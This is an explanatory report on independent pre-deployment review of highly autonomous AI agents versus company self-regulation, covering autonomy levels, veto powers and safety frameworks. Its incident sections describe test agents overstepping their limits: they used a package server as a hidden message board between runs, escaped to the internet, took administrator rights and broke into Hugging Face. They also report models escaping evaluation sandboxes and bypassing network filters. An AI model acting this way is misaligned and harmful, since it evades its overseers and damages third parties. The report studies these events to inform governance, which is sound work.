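# Independent review of highly autonomous AI systems before deployment: what real oversight authority requires, compared with industry self-regulation

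## Highly autonomous AI systems and the power to stop them

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as producing text, such as opening web pages, running code, moving files and operating other programs. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the next message, an agent can work on one request for hours, choosing each step based on the last. The strongest agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build at great expense. An agent is highly autonomous when it pursues long tasks and acts on other systems while people approve few or none of its individual steps.

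Developers mostly decide for themselves whether a highly autonomous AI system is safe enough to train, use in-house and release. A United Nations scientific panel, quoted by the technology site The Stack, warned that without independent assessment of the kind that drug and aircraft makers face, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". The question of what an outsider would need to overrule a developer became pressing in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

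### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and the car industry has its levels of driving automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces this history and adopts a scale made for AI agents from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). That paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each of its five levels after the user's remaining role.

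All five use one example, in which a user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its tools and the computer stay the same, and only the division of labour changes.

At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research, opens the reports and downloads the data, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page on request and completes lines of code. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the work. The agent might read and summarise reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can immediately take over its part.

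The user may no longer be able to take over at level 3, where the user is a consultant. The agent leads the work. It proposes the plan, asks which strands of the literature deserve more attention and checks its references with the user, who can pause it and request changes. At level 4 the user is an approver. Before work starts, the user lists the actions that need a sign-off, such as getting past a login screen. The agent then picks its own datasets and comes back only when it needs a password or approval for the report format it has chosen. At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent reads, revises its questions, analyses the data and delivers a finished report with charts. The user can follow the activity log but can intervene only by using an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

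Highly autonomous systems sit at levels 4 and 5, which differ less than they seem to. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs only a click from its user to keep earning money by itself is about as risky as one that needs no click. They also worry that users who have stopped paying attention will approve whatever appears on the screen, and that an agent with its own aims could exploit this.

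Feng and colleagues mainly claim that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable model can run at level 2 if its developer makes it consult. A reviewer can therefore make that choice a condition of approval, and they propose certificates in which an outside body caps an agent's level for a stated set of tools and a stated environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever either changed. But an agent may acquire tools or leave its environment without the developer's knowledge, in which case nobody would apply for a renewal. The same problem affects their view that level 5 may be justifiable inside a sandbox, an isolated computer system that keeps an agent's actions away from the outside world, because the OpenAI agents were also in a sandbox.

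### Five points at which someone can say no

A company's first decision is the training plan, which sets how much computing power and which data to use, which tasks the model will practise on and what behaviour to reward. A refusal at this stage causes the least loss, but it also has the least evidence behind it because there is no model yet to examine.

The next stage is training, during which a model can already act on other systems. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a research environment where agents in training runs had a working computer with a command line and, depending on the task, a browser and a way to install software. Somebody therefore has to decide during training whether the run should continue.

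During internal use, a company's own staff test the model, do research with it or let it write code. This stage can precede release by months, and some models are never released. Release means giving customers access to the model or publishing its weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. After release, a company can still restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall published weights.

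At each of these points, the developing company now makes the decision, within any limits set by its country's law. After release, its customers share in the decision by choosing what to let an agent do. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write that the companies build and decide, independent evaluators can look and warn, and at most laboratories an outsider cannot stop anything. They base this on what the laboratories have disclosed, not on a survey of statutes, and they found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. They also point out that release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. By then, somebody has already chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, and those choices may have made the release inevitable.

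### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control of an AI system from oversight of it. Laws and company policies that promise "human oversight" often treat the two as the same. Control acts on the system itself, before or during operation, to prevent a failure. For example, the electronics that regulate a fuel-injector pump are control, and they work too fast for any person to step in. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, when somebody reviews past decisions, collects reports of near misses or makes the operator pay for harm.

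Some oversight aims at prevention, as when testers attack a system before launch to find its faults, or an alarm alerts a person on call to odd behaviour. Neither prevents anything unless someone can then act on the system, so Manheim and Homewood hold that preventive oversight requires control. On their account, a regulator that forbids a launch is exercising oversight, but the order is only as effective as the company's ability to carry it out.

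They are wary of the human "in the loop" for a similar reason: designers sometimes add a person to an automated process only to satisfy a formal requirement, which makes the process look supervised when it is not. They think autonomy scales in general invite this mistake, because the scales record who decides and who acts but not whether the person understands the situation well enough to do either.

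Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is their subject. Institutional control requires identifiable people and institutions with an effective capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or constrain the action while doing so can still alter the outcome. They must also answer for failing to use that capacity when the situation requires it. If nobody can undo a decision, the capacity has to work before the decision takes effect.

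Manheim and Homewood class an outside body's veto as oversight, while Rosenbacke and colleagues class it as institutional control. They agree that the veto depends on technical means to stop the system and on someone with the knowledge and standing to use them. As a practical test, Rosenbacke and colleagues say a developer that claims to have such an arrangement should be able to give a name, a date and a number that others can measure, and point to a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Their evidence is mostly analogy with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and they concede that the theories they cite do not establish that their proposals would work.

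In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. This definition mainly covers technical ability, but people can keep the technical means to stop a system and still fail to use them.

### Five powers a reviewer may hold

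Outside reviewers differ in what they can do when they disagree with the developer. Five powers, from weakest to strongest, cover most of the range.

1. **To see.** The reviewer has access to the system, the records and the staff. Under an agreement of 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to their missile sites. The inspectors could look, count and report to their own governments.
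2. **To publish.** The reviewer can tell everyone what it found. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes the causes of air crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot order an airline or a manufacturer to make them.
3. **To certify.** The reviewer gives or withholds a formal finding on which others rely. A financial auditor who will not sign a company's accounts can frighten its lenders and shareholders, though the company may go on trading.
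4. **To refuse.** Nothing happens until the reviewer says yes. A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market in this way. A rocket launch has an internal version: the launch team polls every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the pad.
5. **To halt.** The reviewer can stop or restrict something already under way. A bank supervisor can freeze a product, block a dividend and, in the end, withdraw the licence of a bank that has customers and debts.

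The power to halt a system is stronger than the power to refuse its deployment because it overrides a decision the company has already made and others may have come to depend on. A reviewer still needs both powers, because a halt comes too late if the system has already caused irreversible harm.

Holding a power is also different from using it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, bank supervisors send a thousand letters and warnings for every licence they withdraw, and the letters work because the bank knows what could follow. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never its power of last resort. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

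### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs the leading public repository of AI models and datasets, was attacked in July 2026. The behaviour behind the attack dated back to May, and to training.

On 8 May, according to OpenAI's report, an agent in a training run received a task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to break through Artifactory, a program that supplied agents with software packages, but left a file there in the attempt. Four days later, another agent that needed a different file left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory served as a message board between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal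 team saw some of this activity around the same time.

On 11 June OpenAI began to train a new, highly persistent experimental model, which also had access to Artifactory and the messages in it. Willison (2026) gives this date in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a reconstruction of events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 26 June agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security holes, obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. An alarm went off the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test, noticed the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

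The agents' traffic then brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still had not understood the significance of the message board. By 8 July the agents had built another one and were back on the internet.

The agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test, and they inferred that Hugging Face might host it. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials that users had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of the units that process datasets there and download four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. The Independent International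 Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes that no human directed the individual steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true of products on sale, but these agents came close to level 5 inside a company's test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, through monitoring that uses language models to sift security alerts. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not know whose model was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm inside OpenAI led to an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI staff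 reported to Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the signs in May and the decision of 27 June.

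Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. Other cases soon came to light. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' live systems. In those cases the models had escaped from a third party's evaluation environment, so sending a model to outside testers does not remove the hazard. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also names Meta, but that entry is a machine-written summary and deserves less weight.

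### What a review before release would have missed

If a public body had held the power to refuse the release of any frontier model in the summer of 2026, it would have received no application for the model that drove the attack. That model was a research prototype, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A small number of staff used the prototype, and the company never intended to release it. The harm also occurred during testing, when a developer is still gathering the evidence that such a body would review.

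GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, is the harder case because customers can buy it. But OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards in these tests to measure its full ability, so a reviewer of the commercial product would have examined a different configuration. OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That may be true, but those guardrails did not protect Hugging Face from the configuration used in the tests.

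A reviewer involved in decisions earlier would have had more information. The plan for the prototype called for persistence and for collaboration among agents, and the environment gave many agents the same credential. A reviewer following the training runs could have seen unauthorised messages in May, and one with authority over internal use could have challenged the advice of 27 June.

It is less certain whether they would have done so. On 27 June OpenAI itself could have ended the run, since it owned the machines and had seen the activity. But its staff did not understand what they were looking at, and took about two months to work it out even with full access to the company's systems. An outsider with legal authority but poorer access might well have been slower. The argument for giving an outsider that authority rests on incentives, since a person whose work did not depend on the test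 results would have had less reason to let the run continue.

A review that examines models one at a time can also miss problems in the environment they share. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator rights. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage from the UN panel's brief that lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Most of these failures were in the shared environment, where a reviewer examining a single model just before its release would have had little reason to look.

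## What self-regulation by AI companies has and has not done

When OpenAI's responders advised on 27 June that the test could continue, they were working under rules that OpenAI had written and could change. A company can regulate itself in three ways: by adopting its own policy, joining a body that several companies run, or making a voluntary pledge to a government. The value of these rules depends on who can change them and what happens to a company that breaks them.

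### Company safety frameworks

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and the safeguards it will use if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a complete framework would work. The company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then sets a threshold on a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and a measurable standard for the matching safeguard. Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must pause development or deployment if the safeguard doesn't meet its standard, and can resume only when it does.

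A company that writes its own framework can also change it. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" proposed changes and the board approved them. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can overrule it. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged OpenAI to remove that power. The reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

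For years a company that broke its own framework risked only embarrassment. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues note that the meaning of "violation" remains unclear. The fines are small for companies that, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure. A developer may also amend its framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons, so the fines apply only to commitments it chooses to keep in the framework.

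Some technology companies have brought in outside advisers. Google set up an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019 to guide its AI projects and closed it about a week later, after criticism of its membership. Drukarch and Viktorova, in *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, attribute the council's failure to the opaque choice of members and the lack of a structure that gave it authority. Google picked the members, set their task and shut the council down, and the council never had the power to block a Google project. A better choice of members might have quietened the critics, but it would not have given the council that power.

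Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, has more authority because Meta has agreed to follow its rulings on individual posts. But Drukarch and Viktorova report criticism of the board's narrow scope and of Meta's perceived influence over it. A similar board for AI models would need a defined set of decisions that the company could not make without it, and members whom the company could not remove over their rulings.

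### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and on safety frameworks, and its members use it to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This exchange is useful because a flaw that one developer finds may affect the others too.

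The member companies fund and govern the Forum, so they can change what it expects of them. It does not license models and has no authority to stop a member from training or releasing one. A member that ignores its guidance may lose standing with the other members, but they compete with one another and have their own reasons to avoid strict rules.

### Pledges to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The promises included letting both outsiders and company staff attack the models to find faults, protecting the models' weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. Nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept these promises, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*.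 After Donald Trump's election in November 2024 raised doubts about whether the commitments would survive a change of president, a reporter asked all sixteen companies whether they would stand by them. Only some said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is more specific about who checks whom. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

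The signatories agreed to four layers of controls. First, each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues what its developer intends) during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team is to check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors is to receive all the reports and ensure that the company acts on them.

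The auditor assesses only whether the company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Controls can operate as intended and still be too weak, and none of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model until the auditor has reported. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor appointed by government or on a single testing method. They are to meet regularly and develop the standards themselves.

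According to a White House statement reported by CNA, officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably use to judge the controls.

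A company that misses these dates will have broken no law, because the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Federal Trade Commission might charge a company with deceiving the public if it falsely claimed to comply, but not if it openly withdrew. AP found that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised them. The Accord may be most useful as a draft for legislation, since the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. A federal "Super Intelligence Force" announced on 4 October is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*), so its report is due at about the time of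 the January deadlines.

### Restraint in 2026

One argument for leaving decisions with the companies is their knowledge of their own systems. They hold the training records and the unreleased models, and they employ many of the people who understand them.

Companies can also act fast. A developer can stop a training run within the hour or revise its framework in a few weeks. In contrast, Congress still had no clear consensus on the core of a federal AI law in December 2026, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and apply the same practices across countries with different laws.

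The companies have also given up money and time. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. On 7 August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

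On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

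On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tool use. Press Trust of India (2026) gave this account in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

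On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its testers had authorised.

These decisions set the companies back, and they are evidence that a company will sometimes put safety ahead of its schedule. But in every case the company itself decided when to stop and how much to stop, and kept the power to decide when to restart. OpenAI said it would resume the training it paused in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which it would judge for itself. Most of the pauses also followed a failure that had already happened. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company will put safety first, because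 OpenAI gave up a planned product on the basis of its own tests, before any customer had used it.

### Three premises of the case against

Critics of self-regulation argue that the harm falls mostly on people outside the company, that a company that delays loses ground to its rivals, and that a company is not bound by a promise it can rewrite. This argument does not assume that the people who run AI companies are reckless.

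**The harm falls mostly on others.** Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, but its staff had to deal with the break-in. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center described to AP unsafe decisions by developers "whose costs are borne by the American people". This can distort a developer's decisions. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion and carry a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $20 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's expected share is only $200 million, so a developer that counts only its own gains and losses would release the model.

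The benefits of AI also spread beyond the company that sells it. A company may hold back a safe product that would greatly help its users because the product would earn too little. So the premise does not prove that companies take too many risks in general. It is most convincing for rare and severe harms, where the damage to outsiders could far exceed what the developer stood to earn or could afford to pay.

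A company that waits may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that people inside the laboratories "feel really trapped in this race". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies admit outside evaluators to work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which is the one step a company can take without its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though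 he pointed out that Meta had itself delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Company leaders had endorsed a possible pause earlier in the year, but the Future of Life Institute found that each proposal would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. None of the leaders had defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would settle disputes. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also violate antitrust law, which is a practical reason to involve governments.

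The events of August suggest that the penalty for a short delay is small. OpenAI began to roll out Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after disclosing its pause in training. No leading developer has yet paused alone for six months. The penalty for a pause that long may well be large, and companies clearly act as though it would be.

**A promise does not bind a company that can rewrite it.** Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short of what a model's abilities called for. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, however, it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*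 (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Sabina Nong, who led evidence gathering for the Future of Life Institute's index, told Krishan that the company would now consider a pause only if its competitors paused too. The two accounts differ, but in both of them any pause now depends on where Anthropic's rivals stand, which previously mattered only in the exceptional case described in the footnote.

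A promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back, so the public can rely very little on a promise that the company drops at that point. The change does have a serious defence, which is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones reach the frontier first and it loses its influence over how the technology develops. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023.

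OpenAI had written a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are weaker because OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

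Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards collectively. For example, if one developer releases a poorly protected model, a second can reason that its own model adds little to the existing danger, and a third can then point to both. The total risk keeps growing, even though each company may see its own contribution as small.

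Google DeepMind and Meta had also promised to pause unilaterally, and both "voided those commitments entirely", as Nong told Krishan. All four companies had also banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. These reversals strongly support the third premise. But Anthropic did pause some of its training in August, six months after dropping its pledge to do so, so the pledge evidently did not cause the pause. A company may hold back without a binding promise when its leaders think it wise, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so again.

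### How companies have scored against their commitments

Wang and colleagues searched what the sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments had themselves published by the end of 2024 for evidence that they had kept those commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text. A company scored one point for each indicator its documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

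The companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Some of the eleven may have protected their weights without disclosing how, since the details could help thieves. Several of them also do little model development, so the commitment was a poor fit. The study therefore measures what companies disclosed publicly, which may be less than what they did. It also cannot establish that the pledges caused any of the good behaviour it found, because some companies might have done the same without them.

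The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, each at least 60%. Membership may encourage good practice, but these companies might have scored just as well without the Forum, since they are also among the largest and most closely watched in the group and have the staff to produce long safety reports.

Companies made their next round of promises at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, after which twelve published safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management group SaferAI, scored these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. They concede that low scores may be natural in a young field, but they calculate that a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score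 54%, three times the median. A typical company could therefore make up much of its shortfall by adopting methods that others already use.

The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that adopted its peers' best governance practices would score 75%, against a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and most did not mention an executive specifically responsible for risk. Banks ordinarily have both, and an AI company could adopt them without any advance in AI research. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, which makes it hard for outsiders to show that a company has broken a commitment. The study assessed documents, not conduct, so a company with a vague framework could still behave well. Anthropic's score of 34% predates its removal of the pause pledge.

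In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a newer scorecard that covers conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies the institute also graded in the winter of 2025, only Meta improved and four did worse. The lowest marks were for "existential safety", where no company scored above a D+. This category includes each company's plans for keeping very capable systems under control.

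These grades reflect the graders' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers decide how to adapt the models and which safeguards to add. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral took the bottom four places, and their failure to answer the institute's survey appears to have lowered their grades. The finding that four leading companies weakened or withdrew their pause pledges depends much less on the graders' opinions, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

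### Responsible Care and the nuclear industry

The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation than the AI industry, and better data on it. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and manufacturers elsewhere feared public anger and new laws. The industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Members had to follow codes on, for example, pollution prevention and plant safety, but in its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members that broke the codes.

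King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had worked. US law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so they could compare each plant's releases with those expected for its size and industry. They followed members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and after the programme started, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some companies join to improve their reputation and leave the hard work to others.

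The study covers pollution, not accidents. Because companies chose whether to join the programme, the study cannot prove that joining made any of them behave worse. Still, it shows why the public should not treat a signature on a voluntary code as evidence of good conduct. The study also depended on figures that the law required every plant to publish, whether or not it belonged to the programme. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers, and people who score these companies have to rely largely on what the companies choose to disclose.

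Nuclear power is a more favourable example of self-regulation. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but operators' chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

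Peer pressure still had limits. INPO identified management problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and criticised them for years, but the plant's owner did not act on its advice until the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had closed the plant. The Commission ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board of directors, and senior executives left.

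AI developers have some of what made INPO work. An incident at one company can bring investigators to all of them, and the Accord provides for inspections and reports to the board. But in the 1980s most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could help each other run reactors better without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They also have no American regulator that can license them and shut them down on safety grounds, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can with nuclear plants. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, but it used an export-control power and cited national security. That power was not designed to make developers act on an auditor's findings.

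## What makes a reviewer independent

Each company that signed the White House Accord is to hire its own independent external auditor. The auditor may be honest and skilled, but the people it has just assessed decide whether to hire it again. The label "independent" is therefore little proof of independence. Five questions are a better test, and their answers can usually be found in a contract, a statute or a payroll.

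A reviewer's independence depends on who chooses it, because a company that makes the choice itself can shop around for a lenient one. It also depends on who pays, whether the fee covers the work or varies with the result, and who can dismiss the reviewer or decline to renew its contract, and on what grounds. Where its staff come from and where they go next matter too, since an evaluator who owns shares in a former employer, or hopes to join the company under review, has something to lose from a harsh report. Finally, independence depends on who may edit the findings. Editing includes limiting the inquiry beforehand, as OpenAI did when it asked METR and Redwood Research to study only one week of its agents' behaviour.

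Each question applies to three parties: the company under review, the industry as a whole and the government in power. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, depended on plant owners collectively but not on any single owner. Congress funds CAISI, which tests frontier models for the US government, so CAISI does not need the AI industry's money. But it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

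A reviewer is captured when it starts to serve the interests of those it reviews. This can happen without bribery. Officials may hope for a job in the industry or rely on it for information, and after years of working with a company they may come to treat its deadlines as their own.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a reviewer comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Normally, the plant chose the auditor and paid it directly.

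Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all told them the audit system produced unreliable information, even though its rules seemed strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples.

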